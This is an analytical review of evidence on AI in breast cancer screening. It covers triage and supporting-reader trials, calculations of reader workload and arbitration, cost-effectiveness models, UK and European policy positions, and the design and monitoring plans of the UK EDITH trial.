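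Other research supports this interpretation. In most of the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, triage detected about as many cancers as double reading, ranging from 5% fewer to slightly more. The only clear exception was MASAI, which reported 20% more in 2023. Recalls were 11% lower on average. The British trial EDITH also has a triage arm, which may show whether MASAI's Swedish result holds in a programme with different readers and a longer gap between screenings.

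### Calling the second reader only after a disagreement

The main evidence for the supporting-reader rule is a simulation, *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023). It used the records of 280,594 screenings of 180,542 women at seven sites in two countries, with machines from four manufacturers. If the AI agreed with the first reader's decision to recall or not, the AI counted as the second reader. If it disagreed, the simulation used the human second reader's decision and then followed the usual pathway.

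AI agreed with the first reader in 245,395 cases, or 87%. The study reports this as a reduction of "up to 87%" in the cases that need a second human reading. It is easy to misread as an 87% cut in all reading, but someone still has to do every first reading:

- With two human readers: 280,594 × 2 = 561,188 readings
- With the supporting-reader rule: 280,594 + 35,199 = 315,793 readings

That is 44% fewer human readings before arbitration, about the same as in MASAI.

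The study also reports that arbitration fell from 13% of cases to 2%. The 13% is the rate that would result if AI were an independent second reader and all 35,199 disagreements went straight to arbitration, not the rate in ordinary double reading. Under the supporting-reader rule, those cases go to a second human reader instead, and only the 5,056 on which the two humans disagree need arbitration. Replacing most arbitrations with ordinary readings in this way saves considerable time if arbitration is a meeting of several radiologists, but little or none if it is a single reader looking at the images.

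Screening performance in the simulation was at least non-inferior to that of two human readers on every measure. However, like the other simulations that fall back on the second reader's original decision, this one could not show AI detecting a cancer that neither reader had flagged. The rule could still miss a cancer that only the second reader had flagged, because the second reader would not be consulted if AI agreed with the first.

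In practice, second readers would also work under different conditions from the readers in the records, who read every mammogram, almost all of them normal. Under the new rule, they would see only disputed cases and would know that either a colleague or the software had flagged something suspicious. They might recall more of these women, or get used to dismissing the AI's false alarms, as the London arbiters often did. The study calls for research on this effect.

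Results from Aberdeen give the rule some support. The simulated workflow that skipped the second reader when the first reader and AI both passed a mammogram missed no cancers, and de Vries and colleagues calculate that it would have cut the workload by 37%. Another version would have cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer. The study included too few cancers to rule out the first version missing one or two in every hundred elsewhere.

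### The German study kept both readers

PRAIM, the German study with the "safety net" alerts, is often cited alongside MASAI, but in PRAIM two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software only gave the alerts and tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI support with 201,079 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists without it. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar.

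These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it for the mammograms tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers had to change their planned analysis. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had the higher recall rate (4.4% against 3.8%). The adjusted results held up in several checks, but adjustment can't replace random assignment.

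The extra detections also look less valuable than those in MASAI. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose by only 8%, which may be due to chance. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers of the highest grade. Without data on interval cancers, nobody can tell how much of the extra DCIS would have become dangerous.

### Can some mammograms go without any human reader?

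The German researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 57% of mammograms tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists had found 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged mammograms, or about one in 5,800, but that count leaves out any cancers that both radiologists also missed.

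*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on a prospective Spanish trial of this kind of automation in 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba led the team, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Every mammogram went through two pathways in parallel. One was ordinary blinded double reading. In the other, the software classified low-risk mammograms as normal without human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

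The AI pathway found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, 15.2% more than the 6.3 found by double reading (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). The radiologists' workload was 64% lower. But the AI pathway also recalled 14.8% more women and failed the trial's test of non-inferiority for recalls. Detection and recall rose only with standard mammography, by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same.

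In Spain, radiologists recalled more women even though they saw far fewer mammograms. They knew the software had already removed the low-risk ones, which may have made them more suspicious of the rest. As in the Stockholm trial, each woman went through both pathways, so the trial cannot provide separate interval cancer rates for the two.

Retrospective studies suggest how many cancers would be missed if no radiologist read the examinations that AI rated low risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists read only those that AI rated high risk, human reading would fall by about 70% and the programme would miss 2.7% of its screen-detected cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), which used standard mammograms, radiologists would do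 54% fewer readings and miss 1.6% of the screen-detected cancers (15 of 949) if they skipped mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 5.

AI gave the same low scores to 24% of the interval cancers (74 of 305). The original readers had not found these cancers either, so automation would not have made matters worse for most of these women, but AI would not have helped them.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark used AI in routine screening, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, and reading workload fell by a third. The comparison was not randomised, so AI may not explain all of the improvement.

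### What is lost when one person reads alone?

In MASAI's AI group, about 48,900 women (92%) had only one human reader. These lone readers could still ask for a second opinion, and evidently did, because the AI group sent about as many cases to arbitration as the control group (3.8% and 3.7%). But readers ask only when they have doubts, and a reader who has overlooked a tumour has no reason to ask.

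With two readers, the programme often discovers such a mistake within weeks. In the English records analysed by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, whenever only the second reader flagged a cancer, the programme could see and learn from the first reader's miss. When one person reads alone and passes a mammogram that AI also scored low, the programme discovers a missed cancer only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Until then, it cannot tell from its records whether the reader is careful.

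MASAI's 2023 counts allow only a rough estimate of how many more cancers a second human would have found among the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9. Single readers found 36 cancers in this group. The low assumption in the next table is that a second reader would contribute 12% of the cancers found, as in the Norwegian and Dutch studies. The high assumption is that these cancers are harder to find than most, and that each reader independently finds only 60% of them.

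| AI risk score | Cancers the lone reader found | Extra cancers from a second reader | Second readings per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 6 | about 1 to 2 | about 13,000 to 37,000 |
| 8–9 | 30 | about 4 to 12 | about 500 to 1,600 |

On these assumptions, a second reader would be nearly useless for the low scores but might be worthwhile for scores of 8 and 9. However, the radiologists already had AI marks for those scores, which may have helped them find some of the cancers a second reader would have caught. Double reading every mammogram that scored 8 or higher would have more than tripled the number with two readers, and three-quarters of mammograms would still have had only one.

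A low score might also make the lone reader less alert, and the German data hint at this. Among mammograms the software had tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 women, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group they found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, but they also chose which cases to read in the AI viewer and may have moved the doubtful ones to their usual software. With only 45 cancers, the difference is also close to what chance could produce.

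Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in MASAI, but they based this on the unchanged rate of false positives. That rate can show whether radiologists accepted too many of the software's flags, but not whether they missed cancers because they trusted its low scores too much. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists could rely on AI more over time if they come to regard it as safe.

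A programme could check its lone readers by having a second person read a random sample of the low-scoring mammograms. But if a second reader finds only one extra cancer in 13,000 or more mammograms, someone rereading a few thousand would most likely find none, even if the lone readers were missing more cancers than they should. Interval cancers would remain the main check, and they take two or three years to appear.

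## How much work does AI save?

The workload saved by using AI in breast screening depends on which work is measured. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, one human reader with AI needed 46% fewer readings but 60% more arbitrations than two human readers, and used 32% less reader time. None of these figures includes the follow-up tests for recalled women.

### Combining readings and arbitrations

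When AI takes the place of one reader, it removes a human reading for almost every mammogram but creates more disagreements for arbiters to settle. The total workload therefore depends on how long an arbitration takes compared with a reading:

W = R + kA

Here W is the total work, R is the number of first and second human readings, A is the number of arbitrations, and k is the staff time for one arbitration, measured in readings. Kelly and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes as long as five readings, so k = 5:

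- Two humans: 249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616
- One human and AI: 133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983

That is a fall of 32.1%. The readings alone fall by 46.4% rather than by half because the counts include about 9,000 women whose images the software could not process and who would still need two human readers.

The 60% rise in arbitrations sounds alarming, but it amounts to only 4,668 extra arbitrations, compared with 115,973 readings saved. Dividing the second number by the first gives the value of k at which the saving disappears:

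115,973 ÷ 4,668 ≈ 25

Replacing one reader with AI saves about 40% of the work if an arbitration takes as long as two readings, 21% if it takes as long as 10, and 6% if it takes as long as 20.

The assumption of five comes from a 2005 British study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single reading 25 seconds. More recently, de Vries and colleagues reported that first and second readings in Aberdeen take 30 to 60 seconds on average and arbitrations 60 to 120 seconds, which makes k about 2.

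The number of arbiters matters as much as the time each one takes. If two people each spend 132 seconds on a case and a reading takes 25 seconds, k is about 10 or 11. With five radiologists, as at some of the Dublin meetings, k would be about 26, and replacing a reader with AI would save no reader time.

The AI's operating point also affects the saving, because a lower one flags more cases, which leads to more arbitrations. In the London live test, Kelly and colleagues aimed to keep the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the number with two human readers. If arbitrations in their simulation had reached that limit, the saving would have been 20% at k = 5 and zero at a k of about 10.

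### Why the arbitration rule matters

Warren and colleagues counted the work separately for their two London centres, which have different arbitration rules. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Discordant cases only | Every flagged case |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, two humans | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Readings, one human and AI | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations, two humans | 891 | 2,558 |
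| Arbitrations, one human and AI | 2,158 (+142%) | 3,125 (+22%) |
| Time saving stated by Warren and colleagues | 36% | 44% |
| Time saving from the formula at k = 5 | 33% | 34% |
| Value of k at which the saving disappears | 18 | 40 |

Arbitrations more than doubled at the first centre because its two human readers had rarely disagreed. At the second centre, human readers flagged many more women, and every case they flagged already went to arbitration, so many of the AI's flags replaced flags the second reader would have made.

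Warren and colleagues also assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, yet they report larger time savings than the formula gives. They do not explain their calculation, but dividing the time saved by the time for the human readers' first and second readings alone reproduces their figures. At the second centre, for example, AI saves the equivalent of 19,748 readings, which is 44% of the 45,166 first and second readings. But two human readers also generate 2,558 arbitrations, equivalent to another 12,790 readings. Including these brings the total to 57,956 and reduces the saving to 34%.

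At k = 5, the two centres would save almost the same share of their reading time, but the choice of denominator makes the second centre look much better suited to AI. The second centre adds fewer arbitrations, but it already does a lot of arbitration, which AI does not reduce.

These calculations leave out the 4,354 women whose mammograms the software could not process. Adding two readings for each of them to the totals with and without AI lowers the combined saving for the two centres from 34% to about 31%, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues found. In Google's summary of the research, Xi and Golden nonetheless put the saving in reader time at 36–44%.

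### What the other studies counted

| Study | How AI was used | What the figure counts | Change in human work | Observed or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Lång and colleagues) | AI triage | All readings, including those at arbitration | −44.3% | Observed in a randomised trial |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower and colleagues) | AI second reader | First and second readings only | −50% | Calculated, since two radiologists read every mammogram |
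| GEMINI (de Vries and colleagues) | No second human if the first reader and AI agree | All readings, with each arbitration as one reading | up to −44% | Simulated |
| GEMINI | No second human if the first reader and AI both pass the mammogram | The same | −37% | Simulated |
| GEMINI | AI additional reader | The same, with one person reviewing each AI flag | +6% | Live, but two or three people reviewed each flag |
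| GEMINI | AI additional reader, and no second human if the first reader and AI both pass the mammogram | The same, with one, two or three people reviewing each AI flag | −31%, −25% or −19% | Partly simulated |

The MASAI figure is the most reliable of these because the hospital's radiologists actually did less reading. They made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, although the groups were almost the same size. The AI group's total exactly matches a count that treats each arbitration as two readings, one for each radiologist at the meeting.

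The saving in MASAI would also remain if arbitrations took much longer, because the two groups had almost the same number of them (1,584 and 1,576). If each arbitration had taken as long as five readings, the saving would still have been 42%. In MASAI, a high AI score leads to a second human reading, not directly to arbitration, so the software's false alarms do not automatically add to the arbiters' work.

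For Stockholm, Dembrower and colleagues calculate that replacing one radiologist with AI would save 100,000 readings per 100,000 women and add 1,562 arbitrations. If an arbitration takes as long as five readings (k = 5), the saving is 39%. An arbitration would have to take as long as 64 readings to eliminate the saving. The trial itself created extra work, because it removed no human readings and the AI's flags increased the number of arbitrations by almost half.

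Dembrower and colleagues also describe a 100% workload reduction if AI were the only reader, but that figure again covers only first and second readings. Arbiters would still discuss 5,689 cases per 100,000 women, so the saving at k = 5 would be 88%.

The 6% increase in GEMINI is too low for the way the Aberdeen service worked. GEMINI counts each of the 1,345 extra reviews as one person's work, but two or three senior readers took part in each. Counting every reader gives an increase of 12% to 18%. For the same reason, the study's headline saving of 31% applies only if the service lets one person decide each of these cases. The figures also exclude the women whose images the software could not read. Including them reduces the 31% to about 28%.

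### From readings to hours

Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved in MASAI rather than measuring it. They calculated that the reading in the AI group would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months less, assuming 50 mammograms an hour. That is about 740 hours for 36,886 fewer readings. Those readings would take about 420 hours at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds each, and about 1,270 hours at the Swedish hospital in Linköping, where radiologists read about 29 mammograms an hour.

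The formula also assumes that every reading takes the same time. AI triage mostly removes second readings of mammograms with low scores, which are probably among the quickest, so 44% fewer readings may save less than 44% of the time. Suspicious cases can take longer. In the extra reviews in Aberdeen, senior readers recalled 0.8% of the women whose cases they decided within 30 seconds, but 17% of those whose cases took one to two minutes.

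AI could also change how long each remaining reading takes. In MASAI, radiologists looked at about the highest-scoring 30% of mammograms both without and with the software's marks, which presumably took longer. They may have been faster with mammograms they knew had scored low.

De Vries and colleagues argue that the additional reviews in Aberdeen did not increase overall reading time, because readers finished about 90% of them at least as fast as a routine reading. But the reviews still added time, because the service used AI as an additional reader and removed no other work. Based on the recorded durations, the reviews took roughly 12 hours, or 24 to 35 hours of staff time with two or three readers present. At 45 seconds per reading, the first and second readings for the same group of women would take about 270 hours.

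### Who does the remaining work?

AI can reduce the total workload but give senior readers more to do. Kelly and colleagues note that some English services allow radiographers to read mammograms but not to arbitrate. If AI replaces a radiographer's readings but leads to more arbitrations that only radiologists may do, it moves work to the group that is harder to recruit.

The counts from the London centre that arbitrates only discordant cases can illustrate the problem, with an invented division of labour. Suppose radiologists do all the first readings and arbitrations there, radiographers do all the second readings, and k is 5.

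| | Two humans | One human and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' work | 27,474 | 33,809 | +23% |
| Radiographers' work | 23,019 | 0 | −100% |
| Total | 50,493 | 33,809 | −33% |

At the other centre, radiologists' work would rise by only 8% on the same assumptions. Either centre could avoid the increase by giving radiographers more of the first readings or by training some of them to arbitrate, like the four consultant radiographers in the study by Warren and colleagues.

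In Aberdeen, five readers with at least five years of experience did the extra work. Two or three of them took part in each of the 1,345 reviews, so each reader did about 540 to 810 on average over roughly seven months. The combined workflow would free far more reading time than these reviews took, but some of it would be the time of less experienced colleagues, because the service pairs inexperienced readers with experienced ones.

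AI triage also relies on experienced staff. In MASAI, radiologists needed at least two years' experience to read alone. This rule made little difference in Malmö, where 15 of the 16 radiologists qualified, but a department with many new readers would find it harder to share out the work.

Mammograms that the software cannot process still need two human readers. If a service had to double-read the roughly 15% of cases that were excluded from the London live test, replacing one reader would reduce first and second human readings by about 43%, not counting any extra arbitration. The service would also need enough staff to cover a failure like the IT error in Aberdeen, which affected 29% of the women.

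### A recall takes longer than many readings

Most workload figures leave out the assessment clinic. Hovda and colleagues allow one hour of a radiologist's work for each recall, which is as long as about 88 readings at the Norwegian average. Even a small change in the recall rate can therefore affect workload more than a large change in arbitration.

The Dutch simulation by Van Winkel and colleagues, which had no arbitration, shows what could happen if every AI flag led to a recall. Replacing one radiologist saved 42,236 readings, or about 480 hours at the Norwegian speed, but added 868 recalls, which would take about 870 hours. Arbitration therefore saves time even when it is slow, because an arbiter who takes as long as five readings to dismiss a false alarm prevents a recall that would take as long as 88.

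In the London study with real arbiters, recalls fell by three per 1,000 women. This small and uncertain fall would save about three hours, on top of the roughly nine hours of reading time saved. Using AI as an additional reader increases recalls, and the extra recalls in Aberdeen would have taken 55 hours.

MASAI lies between the two. In the 2023 analysis, the AI group had 44 more recalls than the control group. At an hour each, these would use up 44 of the roughly 740 hours saved. The AI group also had 41 more detected cancers, so most of that time was not wasted.

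### Does it save money?

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) uses a computer model of the British programme that follows women from their first invitation at 50 until death. It takes the effect of AI on accuracy from ScreenTrustCAD. The table gives the results per woman invited, compared with two human readers. Health is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where 1 is a year in full health.

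| | Change in lifetime cost | Health gain |
|---|---|---|
| One human and AI | −£31 | 0.00019 QALYs |
| Two humans and AI | +£73 | 0.00023 QALYs |
| AI alone | −£160 | 0.00009 QALYs |

The health gains are tiny; 0.00019 QALYs is less than two hours in full health. For AI alone, the uncertainty range includes a loss of health, so the argument for it in this model is almost entirely financial. Adding AI to two human readers costs about £317,000 per QALY, far above the £20,000 limit that Hill and Roadevin use for good value.

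The savings depend on how much a human reading costs. Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11, compared with £5.91 for AI (£2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computer systems, staff time and oversight). The £25.11 seems very high. They give an average radiologist's salary of £113,962, or about £71 an hour for 1,600 working hours a year, so £25.11 would pay for about 21 minutes. They also allow for locum staff, workload and arbitration, but the figure is hard to reconcile with readings that take about a minute. If a human reading cost less than £5.91, replacing a reader with AI would no longer save money on reading.

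In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a reading much lower, at €2.70, and the cost of an arbitration at €5.40. They modelled AI triage as Linköping University Hospital uses it, with two readers for scores of 8 to 10. For 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, AI reduced human readings from 35,229 to 23,419. This saved €20,703, but the AI licence cost €20,840.

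The model still shows an overall saving of €59,320 because it predicts lower cancer treatment costs. That prediction is doubtful because Lyth and colleagues assumed that every extra cancer found with AI in MASAI's 2023 report would otherwise have become an interval cancer. This assumption roughly halves the number of interval cancers, but in the trial's later results, the largest reduction within the confidence interval was 35%.

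Excluding the treatment savings, AI roughly broke even in Linköping. MASAI's own rule, which requires two readers only for a score of 10, would remove more readings. By the same method, it would save about €27,000 on reading, some €6,000 more than the licence costs.

A radiologist's hourly pay may also understate what the time is worth to a programme that cannot fill its posts. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortage of consultant clinical radiologists in the United Kingdom and report that some screening services already send mammograms elsewhere for reading. Lyth and colleagues give a price of €4.80 for each reading by an outside company. At that price, the readings AI saved in Linköping would be worth about €37,000, well above the cost of the licence.

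## On what terms are screening programmes adopting AI?

Programmes are turning to AI partly because they are running short of people to read mammograms. UK officials project a 40% shortfall in consultant radiologists by 2028, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, an article sponsored by the mammography company Hologic. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, expects more than a fifth of the breast radiology workforce to retire by 2030, as quoted in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Meanwhile, the NHS invited 2.75 million women for screening in 2024/25, 10% more than the year before.

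NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* suggests that AI could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". The programme carries out about 2.1 million screenings a year. If AI replaced the second reader in all of them, it would save about 24,000 hours at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, the working time of 15 full-time radiologists. At the slower pace of the Swedish hospital in Linköping, it would save the working time of about 45. The claim is plausible only if it means hundreds of readers would each get some hours back, and extra arbitration would take up some of those hours. Harden welcomes the research but warns that it "won't be a quick fix".

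### Why the UK has held back

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in the four UK countries on screening. It commissioned a review of AI in 2021, and *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (2021) reports that the review found the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity to recommend AI for reading mammograms. The committee's current page, *Breast cancer*, still refers to that conclusion. In June 2026, de Vries, who led the Aberdeen study, said in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) that the committee did not recommend AI.

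The UK National Screening Committee's main concern is that AI could change the balance of benefit and harm. *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warns that the wrong system could make screening more harmful, for example by adding to overdiagnosis. The committee's position paper, *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), also stresses the need to maintain or improve specificity.

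The committee cites an independent review from 2012, which estimated that British screening prevents around 1,300 deaths a year and that about three women are treated unnecessarily for each death prevented. That is roughly 3,900 women a year. If AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, the programme would diagnose about 2,100 more cancers annually. The number of women treated unnecessarily would rise by about 5% if a tenth of these cancers were overdiagnosed, and by 27% if half were.

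The committee will therefore not base its decision on a higher cancer detection rate alone. The later *UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes in cancer screening* covers outcomes that researchers can measure before they know whether screening reduces deaths. According to the statement, the committee weighs deaths and illness prevented against harms, and also considers fairness, acceptability, feasibility and cost.

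### What other European countries allow

The European Commission's guidelines, as printed in July 2026, suggest that programmes should not replace double reading with a single human reader supported by AI. They do suggest adding AI support to double reading, with arbitration for discordant cases. Both recommendations are conditional, and the panel rates the certainty of the evidence as very low, compared with moderate for double reading by humans.

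According to the European Commission's *Working groups*, the panel met to decide on AI recommendations in July 2023, long before MASAI's full results were available. The use the panel favours may find more cancers, but it does little to ease the shortage of readers. The European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines* lists an Italian adaptation of the AI guideline. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare is adapting the European guidelines more generally.

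German practice is close to the European advice. In interviews with AuntMinnieEurope, Christiane Kuhl of Aachen University Hospital says that the national programme neither encourages AI nor accepts it as a replacement for a radiologist. Alexander Katalinic, who led the PRAIM study, says that many radiologists nevertheless use it alongside double reading. The national rules are more than 20 years old and do not forbid additional examinations, but radiologists receive no extra payment for using AI. Work is under way to include AI in the rules, which would provide a basis for payment.

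In March 2024 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised that preparations for AI should begin, saying it could support readers and help identify women at higher risk. The Dutch programme is centralised, so it is harder for one clinic to adopt AI on its own. In Austria, private institutes do much of the screening, and many already use some form of AI. Radiologists there often read the mammogram while the woman waits, so they value AI more for reassurance than for sorting a long list of cases.

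Local decisions have also mattered in Sweden, where Sankt Göran in Stockholm has replaced one reader with AI and Linköping uses AI triage. Britain's programme is standardised nationally. Elisabetta Giannotti, another of the researchers interviewed, says any change there needs robust evidence, preferably from the UK, that the change works and is worth the cost nationwide.

### How EDITH works

The UK is seeking that evidence through a randomised trial, EDITH. The trial's registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier*, and NHS England confirms that Cambridge is the first site.

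Progress has been slow. In May 2023, the UK National Screening Committee (2023) sponsored a call for researchers to run such a study. When the government announced EDITH in February 2025, BBC News' *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start that April with five AI systems. The trial started 19 months late, with four systems. The government's announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), claimed that AI already enables one specialist to do the work of two "safely and efficiently", although the trial is meant to test whether it can.

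EDITH randomises clinic days instead of individual women. Everyone screened at a centre on a given day belongs to the same group, and each centre uses all three ways of reading:

| Group | Who reads the mammogram | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two humans | The usual cases |
| AI second reader | One human, then AI | Disagreements about recall |
| AI triage | One human if the AI score is low, two if it is high | Disagreements about recall, and every mammogram with a very high AI score |

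Readers in the triage group can see the AI's assessment, but they cannot dismiss a mammogram with a very high score by themselves, because it always goes to arbitration. This gives arbiters a chance to catch a cancer that both readers would have passed, but arbiters can still dismiss it, as they often did in the London study by Warren and colleagues.

Humans make the final decision in every group. According to the registry entry, at least one expert looks at every image and at least two make the final decisions about cancer detection. The two-expert requirement presumably applies to recalls, since one reader can pass a low-scoring mammogram alone.

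None of the groups has AI supporting two human readers for every mammogram, the only use the European panel favours. EDITH mainly tests whether the NHS can manage with fewer human readings.

Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the participating systems on stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine. Without this test, it would be hard to separate the quality of a system from that of the readers who used it.

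Women take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* explains that a centre may begin with a short period in which two humans read as usual while AI also analyses the images. This lets staff check that the software works and get used to its results. During this period, they may also consider the AI result when deciding whom to recall.

### What would count as success

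EDITH has two primary outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers compare each AI group separately with double reading. They regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they based on MASAI. For the recall rate, they test non-inferiority and allow no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women.

The registry entry does not make clear how large a gain in detection the researchers must observe. With about 220,000 women in each group and English detection rates of about 9 per 1,000, a true gain of one per 1,000 would have a better than 90% chance of producing a statistically significant increase. But the entry states the hypothesis to be rejected as a difference of less than one per 1,000. Rejecting that would take an observed gain of about 1.6 per 1,000, more than the 1.4 in MASAI. These estimates, and those below for recalls and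 interval cancers, ignore the modest loss of precision from grouping by clinic day.

EDITH's recall margin is strict. The two NHS studies of Google's software used a five-point margin for specificity, which would have allowed about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. EDITH's margin also includes recalls that lead to a cancer diagnosis, so if AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women and causes no extra false alarms, it uses half of the margin.

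If centres recall about 4% of women, chance variation means that an AI group could have only about one extra recall per 1,000 women and still show that the true increase is below two per 1,000. MASAI's AI group had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 than its control group, so the same increase in EDITH would probably fail the test. To pass while finding many more cancers, AI would have to reduce false alarms.

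Two humans read any mammogram that the software cannot process, but the woman still counts in the group to which the trial assigned her. The results will therefore show how each method works for everyone screened. If the software cannot process one in ten mammograms, as in Aberdeen, AI must find 1.1 extra cancers per 1,000 mammograms it can process to gain one per 1,000 overall.

### When will interval cancers be known?

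The primary analysis will not include interval cancers. The researchers plan a final analysis once every woman has attended another screening or had more than three years of follow-up. The registry entry gave November 2028 as the expected date for the last woman to join, but recruitment began almost seven months later than planned, and NHS England expects it to take three years. If recruitment ends in late 2029, the interval cancer results can't be complete before late 2032.

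Even then, they may not be conclusive. If the rate is 2.9 per 1,000, as in Kelly and colleagues' NHS records, EDITH would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 15%, but only about a 60% chance of detecting one of 12%, the size of the uncertain difference in MASAI.

### What to monitor after adoption

A programme that adopts AI has to keep checking it, because the software, the X-ray machines and the readers' habits all change. One of the EDITH trial's objectives is to develop a method for monitoring AI in a national rollout, and the trial will record most of the measures it would need.

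Some problems show up much faster than others. The next table estimates how many women a programme must screen to have an 80% chance of noticing each of several example changes, assuming it knows its earlier rate precisely.

| Measure | Change | Women needed | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration rate | 4% to 5% | about 3,000 | Days |
| Share of mammograms that AI flags | 6% to 7% | about 4,400 | None |
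| Share of screen-detected cancers that AI flagged | 91% to 86% | about 29,000 | Weeks |
| Cancer detection rate | 9 to 8 per 1,000 | about 70,000 | Weeks |
| Interval cancer rate | 2.9 to 3.2 per 1,000 | about 250,000 | Up to three years |

A rise in the arbitration rate is a useful early warning, but it doesn't show whether AI or a new reader is flagging more healthy women. The share of mammograms that AI flags is a more direct sign of a problem with the software, as it was in the London live test.

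The AI's scores can drift after a software update or when a centre replaces its X-ray machines. The programme can test an update before using it by running the new version on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes it knows. Stored images are less help with a new machine, because they come from the old one. After replacing a machine, the centre needs a period like the one at the start of EDITH, in which AI analyses new images while two humans still read them.

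If the software starts to flag too many women, raising the operating point will bring the number back down. But if the software has become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, the share it flags may look normal after the adjustment while it misses more cancers. The programme should therefore also check how many of the cancers found by human readers the AI had also flagged.

The number of mammograms that AI cannot read also matters for staffing and fairness. A sudden increase may mean a technical failure. If the rate were consistently higher for some groups of women, those groups would benefit less from AI.

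EDITH will report results by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, but individual centres will rarely have enough cases to do the same. A reliable check for bias in a small minority might need several years of data from many centres.

The same is true of interval cancers. A centre that screens 20,000 women a year would need more than 12 years, and so more than 240,000 women, to notice the increase in the table. The English programme screens that many women in less than two months, but it would have to separate the results by AI system. By the time the cancers appear, a centre may also have changed its software, operating point or machines. The programme can link a missed cancer to the right system only if it recorded all three for every mammogram.

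### Adopt now or wait?

The case for adopting AI now is that waiting also has drawbacks. If AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, each year of delay means later diagnoses for some of the 2,100 women whose cancers it would have found, although others would be spared unnecessary treatment. There is also a shortage of readers, and many of the breast radiologists now nearing retirement will have left by the time EDITH has its first results.

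Katalinic considers the evidence from MASAI and PRAIM sufficient to give up double reading by humans when AI is used. Kuhl would go further and let AI read screening mammograms alone, with radiologists seeing only those it flags. The Aberdeen team argues that AI could also allow affected women to be notified after three days instead of 14. That claim comes from a press release involving the software's developer.

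The main historical argument for waiting comes from computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms and was widely adopted by American clinics. According to Giannotti, British trials found no significant increase in cancer detection but more false positives, and the NHS never introduced it. Katja Pinker, a radiologist at Columbia University, adds that long-term data showed no improvement and sometimes worse results. But she points out that the old software learned from little data and relied on hand-designed features. MASAI's results are already better than that record, so the precedent is more a reason to test AI properly than to expect it to fail.

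Adopting AI can also make later research harder. If every centre introduces it at once, no group with two human readers will be left for comparison, just as few single-reading groups remained once double reading became routine. Adoption would be hard to reverse too, because a programme that has stopped training second readers cannot replace them quickly.

A programme can avoid some of this by introducing AI gradually and at random. EDITH will use AI for about 440,000 women, or roughly 7% of those screened over three years, while another 220,000 have ordinary double reading. If officials in a country feel they can't wait until 2032, they could expand AI in the same way, leaving it out on some randomly chosen clinic days until the interval cancers are known.
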